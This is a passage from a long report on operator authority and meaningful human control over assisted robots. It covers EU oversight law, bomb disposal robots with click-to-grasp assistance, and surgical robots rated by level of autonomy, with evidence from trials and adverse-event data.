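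That last possibility separates meaningful human control from operator authority. A stapler that will not fire on tissue that is too thick may track a surgeon's reasons very well while overriding the surgeon's command, and the outcome may trace back to an engineer. This arrangement could be good for society. But a maker could also claim "meaningful human control" for a robot whose operator decides nothing, so a buyer should ask which person has control. The tracking condition also becomes hard to apply when the designer's reasons conflict with the operator's, because somebody has to choose whose reasons are relevant.

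Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, with van den Hoven among them, turned the philosophy into four properties that engineers can work towards:

- The people and the software have an explicitly defined set of morally significant situations in which the system may operate. For a rescue robot, the definition might include searching rubble but exclude lifting a beam off a trapped person.
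- People and software have suitable and compatible representations of the situation and of each other. The operator knows which object the software is aiming at, and the software has the operator's real goal on its list.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. An operator with half a second to react does not carry the blame for failing to react in a quarter of a second.
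- Explicit links connect what the software does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. If a designer set the grip force, the records identify the designer and the designer knew what the force could do.

The four tests and the record provide evidence for most of these properties. None of the properties has a numerical threshold, and one number probably could not suit every job. Somebody still has to decide that missing 5 per cent of wrong grips is acceptable in a warehouse but not in an operating room.

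### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator with limited control over an automated system may take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while flying it by hand.

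A robot's log could make this problem worse if it recorded every joystick input but not the software's commands. The investigator would then have detailed evidence about the operator and almost none about anything else.

Operators sometimes do deserve blame. An operator who had ten seconds, a clear picture and a working stop button, but was reading messages on a phone, cannot blame only the software. This is consistent with Elish's argument, which concerns blame that exceeds control. If a replay shows that a prompt, reasonable correction would have prevented the harm, the investigator can ask why the operator did not make it. If the job required hours of uneventful watching, whoever designed it would be partly responsible.

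Ben Green made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Green's proposal would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and approve the decision.

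Green's evidence applies only partly to robots, because a robot operator often sees the arm heading for the wrong object, while an official who sees a risk score may never learn whether it was wrong. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues caught most of the robot's errors, but the study's conditions made those errors easy to expect.

Imperfect oversight can also be useful. If the software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 actions and the operator catches half of these errors, harm falls by half. That benefit disappears if the maker uses the operator's presence to justify software that fails twice as often. For robots, the most useful part of Green's argument is therefore the demand for evidence before use. A seeded-error test is one way to provide that evidence.

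### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal rule on human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this job must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

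- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

This is a fairly good list of what an operator needs. The part on automation bias is the weakest because it requires only awareness, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

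However, Article 14 will not apply directly to most robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

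| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus entered into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 applies to listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 applies to high-risk AI in other regulated products, and the equivalent rules for machinery must apply by this date |

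The Omnibus did not move medical devices, so Article 14 should apply directly to high-risk AI in surgical robots from August 2028. The Commission can limit some requirements where other product law already gives the same protection.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a robot's AI counts as high-risk. Software used solely for user assistance, convenience or automation does not qualify, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A maker might describe goal inference as user assistance, and lawyers could argue over whether software that guesses the wrong goal while working as designed has failed.

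Technical standards might eventually make these duties more precise. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only the quality management standard had appeared by then. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development after the standards bodies missed two deadlines.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

From January 2027, makers will have to follow the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Several of its requirements affect operator authority, even without the coming AI rules.

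A control must move consistently with its effect. This seems to count against an arm that goes mostly sideways when the operator pushes the joystick forward, as in the example with α at 0.8. But the Regulation sets no limit on the angle between the joystick's movement and the arm's, and a maker could argue that the control's effect is to indicate a goal. Makers must also avoid giving operators "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which Bainbridge warned about.

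Most machines need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode and stops the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks. A broken connection must not lead to a hazardous situation or make the machine start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding. Remote-controlled mobile machines must have devices that stop them automatically and immediately if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. A maker who wants such a machine to retreat or finish its task after losing the link has to reconcile that behaviour with this rule.

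For mobile machines that work without constant human interaction, the Regulation allows a remote supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area. Under the definitions used for the vial-fetching arm, this authority is little more than a veto. The limit has a safety purpose, since a person who checks on the machine only occasionally is badly placed to steer it.

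Where relevant, machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work at varying levels of autonomy must also tell operators what they are going to do and why, in a form the operators can understand. It is debatable whether a robot counts as self-evolving if its learned model no longer changes after the robot leaves the factory.

These machines must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. All machines within the Regulation's scope must be able to identify the safety software installed on them, and makers must enable a log of interventions and safety software versions that lasts five years after each upload. Both kinds of record are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These rules don't give an injured operator the right to see the data or require a recording of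 the joystick, the screen or α.

The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes and machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories. A police force that buys a robot specially designed for police work therefore has to set its own requirements.

### What neither law requires anyone to measure

Neither Article 14 nor the Machinery Regulation requires a maker to measure how long an operator takes to stop the robot over its real link, including reaction time. Neither sets a maximum for α or requires a maker to disclose its value. They also don't require a maker to test how many wrong suggestions operators catch or how they manage when the assistance fails, or to measure how much the outcome depends on the operator, with the responsibility measure R or any other method.

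European lawmakers do require numbers for other properties. Under the Machinery Regulation, the instructions must give the noise level at the operator's workstation if it exceeds 70 decibels, along with its uncertainty and the measurement method. Makers of hand-held machines must do the same for vibration. Noise and vibration are easier to measure, and engineers have long agreed on how to do it, but there is no agreed method for measuring operator authority.

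A regulatory authority could still ask for a stopping time or a miss rate as evidence that oversight is "effective", and future standards could specify how to measure them. Until then, a buyer can write the four tests into the purchase contract, specifying the number of trials, the latency and the permitted failures. The contract can also require the maker to repeat the tests after any update that changes the software's suggestions or its share of control.

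## Bomb disposal robots

A bomb disposal team sends a robot to a suspicious object so that nobody has to stand beside it. Armed forces call the work explosive ordnance disposal (EOD). A robot's mission has roughly five stages: it approaches the object, inspects it, handles it if something has to be moved, acts to make it safe, and withdraws. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) reports that technicians usually teleoperate these robots, mainly to scout and to deliver explosives for detonation.

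The person steering the robot may not be the one who decides what it should do. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military explosive ordnance disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. In these teams, the Team Leader makes the final decision but treats every member as an expert and expects them to speak up during the mission, though only some of them operate the robot. The leader can therefore decide only on what somebody has noticed and mentioned. If software chooses where to grip a bag and doesn't display the choice, neither the operator nor the leader has made it.

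When the robot cannot do a job, the Team Leader may have to put on a bomb suit and do it by hand, right next to the device.

Carpenter found that team members did not expect of their robots what they expected of one another, although some people gave the robots human traits. In an Army recruitment video from 2010, a soldier calls the team's robot "mini-Dean", after its driver, Sergeant Dean. The Verge Today's *When robots become friends can emotions cloud decision making* describes an interviewee joking about telling a driver's attitude from the way the robot moved. That makes sense for a robot that copies its driver, but software that smooths or completes the movements would hide some of those signs from the rest of the team.

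### From joint control to clicking

In 2008, operators of fielded explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) robots had to control every movement of the arm, according to *Low-cost semi-autonomous manipulation technique for explosive ordnance disposal robots* (Czop, Del Signore and Hacker, 2008). Their US Navy laboratory proposed a low-cost way to automate some of these movements, because teams treat the robots as expendable. The prototype arm could move to a point the operator clicked on, move a set distance, turn to a set angle, return to a saved position, or replay a recorded series of movements.

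The operator chooses the destination when saving a position for the robot's arm, but the surroundings may have changed by the time the arm returns to it. If an operator records a movement on an open road and replays it beside a parked car, the arm could hit the car door unless the software checks for obstacles.

With Navy and Army funding, the company Autonomous Solutions went further. Johnston, Alberts and colleagues, in *Manipulator Autonomy for EOD Robots*, describe a robot that builds a three-dimensional model of the scene from its sensors. The operator clicks on a point in a flat picture. Because a click cannot specify depth, the software follows a line from the viewer through that point and selects the first surface it meets in the model. When the operator presses a "go to" button, the gripper moves there by itself. "Click and grasp" adds a basic plan for gripping the object.

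The operator's choice then depends on the model's accuracy. If the sensors missed a thin strap, the line would pass through the strap's position and land on whatever was behind it, and the gripper might push the strap aside on the way. Johnston and colleagues also suggest steering by the model when the radio link can't carry video, but anything that had moved since the last scan would appear in the wrong place on the operator's screen.

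Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre, NREC, applied the same idea to driving, again with Navy funding. In its *EOD Robot Operator Assist*, the operator clicks on a destination and the robot plans a route and drives there. The operator can take over on the way. A ring of cameras shows the robot's full surroundings, so the operator can look for anything unusual while the robot drives. This division of work is sensible as long as the route is safe to drive over.

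### Soldiers choosing how much to delegate

Idaho National Laboratory let soldiers choose between steering a robot themselves and having it drive itself. *CMMAD Usability Case Study in Support of Countermine and Hazard Sensing* (Walker and Gertman, 2010) describes two weeks of trials at a US Army test site with five soldiers and one specialist in unexploded ordnance. Each participant had less than 45 minutes of training. In "safe" mode they steered with a game controller, while the software slowed the robot near obstacles and kept it out of occupied space. In "target" mode they marked a destination on a map and the robot drove itself there.

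In one scenario, five participants searched three places for explosives with a chemical sensor, using whichever mode they liked. Four steered the robot themselves throughout the search, and all five steered by hand for close inspection. Four let the robot drive itself home, and the fifth had forgotten that it could. Many said they didn't feel they needed to be mentally involved on the way back.

Three participants also tried the robot on a practice minefield. Most preferred target mode there, and they rated its mental workload at almost half that of safe mode. In both modes, the software scanned the ground, classified what it found, and drew a virtual wall around each mine to keep the robot away. A soldier who took the controller could influence the robot's route around a mine, but the software still determined whether a mine was there.

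The soldiers had little to check that judgement against, because the robot had no video camera and its low-mounted laser mapped blades of grass as obstacles. One participant would not have run the robot without a camera. Another wanted the arm to move sideways more slowly, because fast sideways movement near an explosive could "create a dangerous situation".

All the participants said they trusted the system and wanted the Army to field it. However, Walker and Gertman report mainly ratings and preferences and leave the system's performance to companion papers, so their results can't show whether the trust was deserved. Target mode's workload advantage also did not extend to every scenario, since workload did not differ significantly between control methods in the first two, which involved searching for metal and explosives.

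### Plans that the operator approves

The best evidence on handling objects comes from a laboratory at MIT. Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020), in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, recruited 12 experts. Six had a background in explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), including three professional EOD technicians. The other six had operated MIT's robot in a disaster-response competition.

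They controlled a two-armed robot in another room and did three tasks, such as pulling a cylinder out of a box while holding the box steady. Each person did every task twice with each of four methods, which made 288 runs:

- direct control, by moving a small copy of the robot's arms while watching camera views
- the same, with a three-dimensional view added
- placing virtual hands on the screen, after which the software planned the movement
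- approving movements that the software suggested, or rejecting them and placing the hands instead

With the last two methods, the operator watched an animation of the plan, and the robot moved only after the operator approved it.

People took about as long with the suggestions as with direct control. They touched the target by accident less often than with any other method, and reported lower workload. They also got more secure grasps than with direct control by camera alone. Adding the three-dimensional view to direct control slowed people down and did not clearly improve their accuracy. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues suspected that this was because adjusting the view while moving the arms was too awkward.

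Placing the virtual hands was the slowest method, and the EOD group was slower at it than the competition group. The gap disappeared when operators used the suggestions. This matters because bomb disposal technicians may have years of practice with switches and joysticks but none with planning software.

The software had learned the tasks beforehand, and the objects were in the same place on every run. Neither is true when a technician faces an unknown device. Under direct control, operators moved a copy of the robot's arms, which is not how technicians steer most bomb disposal robots. The experiment supports using software that proposes a movement and waits for approval, but it does not support letting the software move the robot without approval.

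### What is in service and what is on trial

The robots that armed forces have bought in large numbers still appear to depend on remote control. The US Army's medium-sized robot is the Man Transportable Robotic System Increment II, or MTRS Inc II. In *Army Robotics Portfolio Update*, McVeigh (2016) calls it "remotely operated" and lists obstacle avoidance and autonomous navigation only among planned experiments. Its maker, FLIR, also calls it "remotely operated", and Teledyne FLIR (2023) announced delivery of the 1,000th robot.

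The Army also required the robot to use government controller software, partly to give the government more control over its configuration. A later update could therefore change which decisions the operator makes without changing the robot's hardware.

In January 2026, the US Navy and Marine Corps ordered 34 of the larger T7 robots, which the Air Force had already bought 170 of in 2021. Fletcher's *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions* (2026) explains that the T7's controls vibrate to give the operator a sense of touch. This gives the operator more information but leaves every decision to them. Shephard's *At the controls* (2023) lists preset positions, like those in the Navy's 2008 prototype, among the functions of Teledyne FLIR's commercial controller.

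More ambitious functions are being tested. ASDNews' *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation* (2025) carries a British Ministry of Defence account of four days of trials in which robots opened doors autonomously and a robot dog disabled explosive devices. The ministry does not say who gave the command to fire the disabling tool. It reports that bomb disposal operators praised the technology but gives no success rates.

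In 2026, British researchers spent several weeks testing drones that use AI to find mines. ADS's *Dstl trials AI-powered drones for rapid explosives detection* (2026) says the researchers worked with an Army bomb disposal regiment, used dozens of replica mines, and could quickly retrain the software to recognise new threats. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* describes a proof of concept, demonstrated in April 2026, that puts similar software on vehicles and a robot dog. A team needs to know how many hazards such a detector misses before relying on it.

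Using a drone for the first look at a site is a simpler change that may help as much at the approach stage. In a US Air Force comparison reported by Army Recognition in February 2026, a backpack drone reached a simulated casualty site within seconds and sent back overhead video before a ground robot had covered half the distance. The team sees the site sooner and still makes every decision about touching anything.

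The largest proposed transfer of authority is in a project for the MTRS Inc II itself. In June 2026, the research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL announced that it was working with the US Army and Navy on a version that would clear unexploded ordnance from areas such as airfields. Christopher Korpela, a roboticist there, said that after identifying a threat, the system would be capable of "placing a charge" or making the threat safe in another way, then continuing its mission. APL did not say in the announcement whether a person would approve each step. A technician could still give the final command to detonate the charge. But if the robot placed the charge without approval, the software would already have decided what counted as a threat and how close to come to it.

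| Function | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving and arm control | McVeigh; Teledyne FLIR | In service |
| Vibration in the arm controls | Fletcher | In service |
| Preset positions | Shephard | On sale |
| Click to drive | NREC; Walker and Gertman | Prototypes; soldiers tried one in the field |
| Click to grasp | Johnston and colleagues | Demonstration |
| Opening doors autonomously | ASDNews | Trial, 2025 |
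| Detecting explosive hazards with AI | ADS; U.S. Army | Trial and proof of concept, 2026 |
| Finding a hazard and placing a charge | Johns Hopkins APL | In development, 2026 |

### A suspicious bag

Suppose a team sends a robot to a bag left beside a bench in a railway station. The operator can click to make the robot drive or grasp, and can use preset arm positions. The robot is imaginary, but developers have demonstrated these functions.

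| Stage | What the operator commands | What the software could settle | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | A place to stop near the bag | Route and speed | The robot brushes against a second device |
| Inspect | A preset viewing position | The arm's path; which objects to highlight | The arm knocks the bag, or nobody looks at an object the software missed |
| Handle | A click on the strap | Exact point of contact, direction and grip | The gripper disturbs the bag |
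| Act | A separate command to use a tool | Any last correction of the tool's position | The tool acts on the wrong place |
| Withdraw | "Return home" | Route; whether the gripper is empty | The robot drags something with it |

When the operator clicks on the strap, the software chooses the exact point of contact and the grip. The operator has delegated both decisions unless they can see the planned contact in time to reject or move it. Someone reading only the command log might conclude that the operator had full control, because the operator gives an explicit command at every stage.

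With most objects, an operator can see that a touch has gone wrong and back away, but with a suspected bomb, nobody may know what a touch will do. At an incident in Leipzig, one question facing technicians was whether moving a drone that might carry explosives would set them off, according to AeroVironment, which makes a remotely operated robot used there.

Pressing a stop button at the first sign of contact is too late. If latency and reaction time add up to half a second, a gripper moving at 2 cm per second travels another 1 cm before it stops. At 2 mm per second it travels only 1 mm, but it has still touched the bag. The operator has to decide before contact, so the robot should halt just short of the object, show the planned contact point, and wait for a separate command. The team also needs to switch the loss-of-link setting from "retreat" to "hold" before the gripper takes the strap.

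### Weighing the case for assistance

Controlling every movement manually does not guarantee that the operator chooses each contact, because someone judging depth from a camera may bump the bag by accident. The experts in the MIT experiment made more unintended contacts under direct control than when approving the software's plans. In that sense, assistance brought the result closer to what the operator wanted.

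The evidence that shared autonomy saves time is weaker. At MIT, the suggestions improved accuracy, but people were only about as fast as they were with direct control. Developers have long promised time savings, and *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* calls time on task a key military measure. On a real job, fewer failed grasps could still shorten the mission and, more importantly, might spare the Team Leader a walk to the device. A technician could reasonably give up some control over the arm to make that walk less likely.

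The same document describes a future in which one technician runs several vehicles. This would weaken the case for operator approval, because a technician watching three robots might approve a bad grasp that they would have caught if they were watching only one.

The Idaho participants delegated the drive home and kept control of the close inspection, which suggests a reasonable division. A bomb disposal team could likewise let the software drive over ground it has already checked, but require an explicit command for each first contact and each use of a tool. The minefield trial shows where this would not be enough, because an operator can steer carefully and still be mistaken about which patch of ground to avoid.

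### Few technicians and few figures

The Idaho and MIT trials together had 18 participants. Only four were clearly working disposal technicians, three at MIT and the ordnance specialist in Idaho. Carpenter interviewed more people about their experience with robots, but did not measure how well they caught a robot's errors.

NSWC Indian Head Division (2026), a US Navy centre for explosives work, reports that military, public safety and international teams tried more than 85 pieces of technology at a five-day event in August 2026. Their feedback informs what the services ask for. The centre's account includes no error rates or stopping times, although such an event would be a good place to measure both.

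Public documents about the robots in service have similar gaps. McVeigh's slides on the MTRS Inc II and Fletcher's report on the T7 purchase omit the latency, what the robot does when the link fails, and how much the software can alter a command. Some of this may be secret because a bomb-maker could exploit it, but a buyer can still demand it in confidence.

Shephard's *Reamda upgrades Grasshopper UGV observation mast* reports that Major Lloyd Davies, who managed requirements for British bomb disposal equipment, said they were hard to define. One requirement could be that the robot must not touch an object until the operator has seen the planned point of contact and given a command to go ahead. This one would be fairly easy to write and to test with a harmless bag.

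## Surgical robots

With some surgical robots, the surgeon makes the main decision in advance, by approving a plan that the machine then carries out. With others, the surgeon moves every instrument throughout the operation. Hospitals call both "robotic surgery", so a patient can't tell from the name whether the surgeon or the machine controls the cutting.

The first surgical robots in the United States carried out a plan. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) identifies a 1992 hip replacement in Sacramento as the country's first robotic operation. The robot, ROBODOC, milled a cavity in the thigh bone to fit the implant. Its successor, TSolution One, prepares bone for hip and knee implants.

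### Who does what in three robots

The IEC's four functions (generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option) separate the two kinds of robot clearly.

| Function | da Vinci | TSolution One | AquaBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | Surgeon | Planning software and surgeon | Surgeon, from live images |
| Selecting | Surgeon | Surgeon, by approving the plan | Surgeon, by approving the treatment map |
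| Executing | Surgeon, through the robot's arms | Robot | Robot |
| Monitoring | Surgeon and bedside team | Surgeon, helped by the robot's fault checks | Surgeon, on ultrasound and camera |

A surgeon using the da Vinci robot sits at a console with a three-dimensional view, and arms at the bedside copy the surgeon's hand movements. The surgeon chooses every cut and stitch but often cannot feel what the instruments touch. *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, calls this missing sense of touch the most commonly cited disadvantage of such systems. A surgeon who cannot feel a blood vessel has to judge by eye how hard to pull on it. The newer da Vinci 5 offers instruments that return some of the force to the surgeon's hands.

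The surgical robot TSolution One starts from a CT scan. According to Lee, Baker and colleagues in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), its software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy. The surgeon shares in the planning by choosing the implant and adjusting its position before approving the plan. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor.

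AquaBeam removes prostate tissue that obstructs the flow of urine. The surgeon marks the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image, and the robot sweeps a high-pressure waterjet across the marked area. The surgeon draws this plan with the patient already on the table, so it is minutes old, while a milling plan may be days old. A later model, HYDROS, uses AI to suggest the outline. The surgeon still approves it but now starts from the software's proposal, which creates a risk of automation bias at a step where there was little before.

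Some robots fall between these two kinds. The maker of TSolution One also sells TMINI, a handheld robotic tool that corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand to keep to the plan. The surgeon can stop by pulling away, but cannot steer the tool a few millimetres off the plan.

### Approving a milling plan

Before a knee replacement in which a robot mills the bone, the surgeon can check the patient's name, the side of the body, the implant's size and angles, and the depth of bone the robot will remove. There is no time pressure, and the surgeon can compare several plans or ask a colleague. The surgeon probably has more authority over these choices than with a hand-held saw, because the plan is easy to revise before the robot makes a cut that can't be undone.

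A CT scan shows bone well but soft tissue poorly, so the surgeon approves the shape of the cut without seeing exactly how tight the ligaments will be or how far the muscles must move to make room for the cutter.

The plan also says where to cut only in relation to the scan. To find the same place on the patient, the team performs registration, which means matching the plan to the patient's anatomy. In one common method, the surgeon touches a set of points on the exposed bone with a probe. The software then searches for the rotation R and the shift t that best fit those points to the bone surface in the scan:

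minimise Σ d(R·pᵢ + t, S)²

Here pᵢ is each touched point, S is the scanned surface, and d is the distance between them. The robot uses R and t to convert the whole plan into movements. A mistake in this step misplaces every cut, however carefully the surgeon checked the plan. If the software's estimate of the bone's position is rotated by 2°, a cut 60 mm from the centre of that rotation will be about 2 mm out of place.

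The software can report how closely the points fit, but a close fit doesn't guarantee an accurate cut. If all the points lie on a nearly spherical part of the bone, the model can rotate about the centre of that sphere and fit just as well. Fitzpatrick (2009) showed that, in a simpler method that matches markers in the scan to markers on the patient, the remaining error at the markers is uncorrelated with the error at the surgeon's target. A better check is to touch a landmark well away from the points used for the fit and see whether the screen shows the probe there.

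The surgeon should therefore approve the plan and the registration separately. The plan specifies what the robot will do on an image of the bone, and the registration determines where it will do that on the patient. By the test for delegation, the surgeon has a veto over the registration, because they can reject the software's answer and touch the points again but cannot work out a better answer themselves.

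Once cutting begins, the surgeon can pause or stop the robot. The console is in the same room, so network delay is negligible. If the cutter moves at 10 mm per second and the surgeon's reaction and the robot's stopping time total 0.4 seconds, the cutter travels another 4 mm. Stopping that quickly may save most of a ligament if the surgeon sees the cutter heading for it. It does not protect against a 2 mm registration error, because a surgeon watching a cutter in a wet cavity is unlikely to notice one.

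Bone can also shift after registration. ROBODOC had a sensor that halted the cutter if the bone moved, and the team then had to repeat the registration. Halting the cutter is a sensible decision to delegate to the robot, since a movement of a millimetre matters and a person might miss it.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the surgeon can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, position and depth of cut | Surgeon, using the planning software | Change any of them before cutting |
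| Match between plan and bone | Software, from points the surgeon touches | Reject it and repeat the registration |
| Cutter's path and speed | Software and its designers | Pause or stop |
| Whether the bone has moved | Sensor, with the surgeon watching | Stop if the sensor misses a movement |
| How to finish after a fault | Surgeon | Register again or finish by hand |

The last row depends on manual skill, which a surgeon who always lets the robot do the cutting may lose.

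### Precision and what patients gain from it

There is good evidence that automated cutting is more precise. In *Robotic-assisted TKA Reduces Postoperative Alignment Outliers and Improves Gap Balance Compared to Conventional TKA*, Song, Seon and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 100 patients to knee replacement with ROBODOC or by conventional methods. After conventional surgery, 24 per cent of the legs were more than 3° out of line, compared with none after robotic surgery. The robotic operations took about 25 minutes longer, and the two groups' scores for pain and function did not differ. One of the researchers, William Bargar, had helped develop the robot, though measuring angles on X-rays leaves limited room for bias.

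A much larger trial by Kim, Yoon and Park (2020) followed more than 1,300 people for at least ten years after knee replacement. It found no difference between robotic and conventional surgery in function or in how long the implants lasted. Either the extra accuracy matters less than surgeons had expected, or the benefit is too small for even this trial to detect.

An early trial on hips shows how a precise robot can still harm patients. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) compared 74 attempted robotic implantations with 80 manual ones. The plan the surgeon approved for the robot covered the bone but not the muscle. Patients in the robotic group had more equal leg lengths and better-aligned implants. However, 11 of the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed later dislocated the new hip, compared with three of the 80 in the manual group. When surgeons reoperated on the dislocated hips,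 they found a torn tendon in every one. Since the bone cuts were accurate, this suggests that the damage came from making room for the cutter.

Surgeons had to finish the other 13 robotic attempts, 18 per cent of the total, by hand because the system failed. A hospital that bought such a robot would in effect have been testing, on nearly one patient in five, what happens when the assistance is removed. The equipment is more than twenty years old, so these failure rates do not describe current robots, but a buyer should still ask for the current rate.

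The waterjet robot, AquaBeam, has stronger results. In the *WATER* trial, Gilling, Barber and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 181 men to AquaBeam or to the standard operation, in which a surgeon removes the tissue with an electrically heated loop. Symptoms improved about as much in both groups. Removing the tissue took 4 minutes with the robot and 27 by hand, but the robot took longer to set up, so total operating times were similar. By three months after surgery, 26 per cent of the men in the robotic group had had a complication that counted towards the trial's safety measure, compared with 42 per cent in the other group. Patients did better when the surgeon gave up control of the movement, at least on the outcomes the trial measured.

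For robots that the surgeon steers throughout, the FDA discussion paper reported differing views on whether technical advantages consistently lead to better outcomes than conventional keyhole surgery. None of this evidence shows whether the surgeons could have caught a bad plan or a bad registration, because the trials compared whole operations without any deliberately introduced errors.

### Reports of harm

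*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, is the largest study of accidents. They examined 10,624 reports that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In about 15 per cent of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and in about 9 per cent an instrument moved or operated unintentionally. In roughly a tenth of all cases, the team had to restart the system, switch to another method or reschedule the operation.

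Unintended operation is the category closest to a loss of operator authority, but it can result from a broken cable as well as from software. The database has no field for whether the operator or the software initiated a movement, and few reports contain enough detail to determine this.

FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a web page for patients and clinicians, describes the limits of reports about problems with surgical robots. Several people may report the same event, and reports may be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified. It can be hard to confirm from a report alone that the device caused the harm. Most reports describe malfunctions such as broken parts or display faults, usually without an injury. Dividing the number of reports by the number of operations therefore doesn't give a complication rate. The true rate may be lower, because some reports are duplicates or describe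 harm the device didn't cause, or higher, because staff don't report every event.

Comparing kinds of robot by their number of reports would be even worse. Da Vinci robots are used in far more operations than milling robots, so they will generate more reports even if they are safer. The most characteristic failure of a robot that carries out a plan may also never reach the database. If the registration is faulty, the robot can mill in the wrong place without malfunctioning. The patient may notice a slight limp a year later, and nobody may connect it with the registration.

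### Counting robots by level

Lee and colleagues searched US records for every surgical robot the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023, including older models with new clearances. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand, and the team identified 49 robots. They rated each on a five-level scale. The surgeon controls a level 1 robot continuously. A level 2 robot can carry out preprogrammed actions for a particular task, and a level 3 robot can also generate a strategy for the individual patient.

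| Level | Robots | Share | With clinical data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 86% | 13 (31%) | da Vinci |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 3 (75%) | AquaBeam, TMINI |
| 3 | 3 | 6% | 3 (100%) | TSolution One |
| All | 49 | 100% | 19 (39%) | |

No robot reached level 4 or 5. The other two robots at level 3 plan prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants, so even the most autonomous robots are nothing like independent surgeons.

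Only 39 per cent of the robots had clinical testing data, but nearly all of those without it were at level 1. Six of the seven robots at levels 2 and 3 had such data. Seven is too few to establish a pattern, and having clinical data doesn't mean that anyone measured whether surgeons could intervene in time. The count covers robot models regardless of how often hospitals use them, so it doesn't show what share of patients are operated on by a robot that cuts by itself.

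The public record is also incomplete about software. Manufacturers had told the FDA about machine learning in two of the robots. For three more, Lee and colleagues found machine learning mentioned in the marketing but not in the FDA summaries, and they did not establish why. A hospital should ask the maker which functions use a learned model, because it cannot rely on the marketing or the FDA summary alone.

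Other authors would place the same machines higher. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article, puts laser eye surgery at level 4, along with bone milling. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, then lasers cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence. The article also describes pacemakers as level 5 "in all but name", because they sense and act for years with no clinician involved.

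The scales disagree because Lee and colleagues classify robots by who chooses the plan, while *Surgery 4.0* classifies them by who alters the tissue. Judging AquaBeam by who alters the tissue would move it from level 2 to level 4. Lee and colleagues' approach is better for judging the surgeon's authority, but it can give too much credit to an approval, because the robot stays at the same level whether the surgeon studies the plan for ten minutes or accepts it at a glance.

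Laser eye surgery also shows that handing a step back to the surgeon might add nothing to their authority. No hand could shape a cornea as finely as a laser does, so a surgeon who insisted on doing it by hand would lose the power to choose the result. Their authority lies in choosing the parameters and deciding whether to operate.

### What the FDA means by a robot

The FDA has long avoided calling these machines robots. Its 2015 discussion paper defined a robot as having "a degree of autonomy" and said that no surgical robot on the market performed minimally invasive tasks autonomously. The agency preferred "robotically-assisted surgical devices", a term that, according to Lee and colleagues, was meant to stress that the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. The FDA's web page describes such a device as "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without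 direct human control".

That describes da Vinci well, but not TSolution One, which mills bone while the surgeon watches. The FDA cleared TSolution One in the same year as the discussion paper, so even then the phrase did not describe all surgical robots. The paper and the clearance are not quite contradictory, because the paper was about instruments that enter through small incisions, and a milling robot works on exposed bone.

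Senhance is a less obvious case. The announcement of its FDA clearance described it as a robotically-assisted device that helps with minimally invasive surgery. Lee and colleagues put it at level 2, partly because it can control the camera automatically, although the surgeon still moves the instruments.

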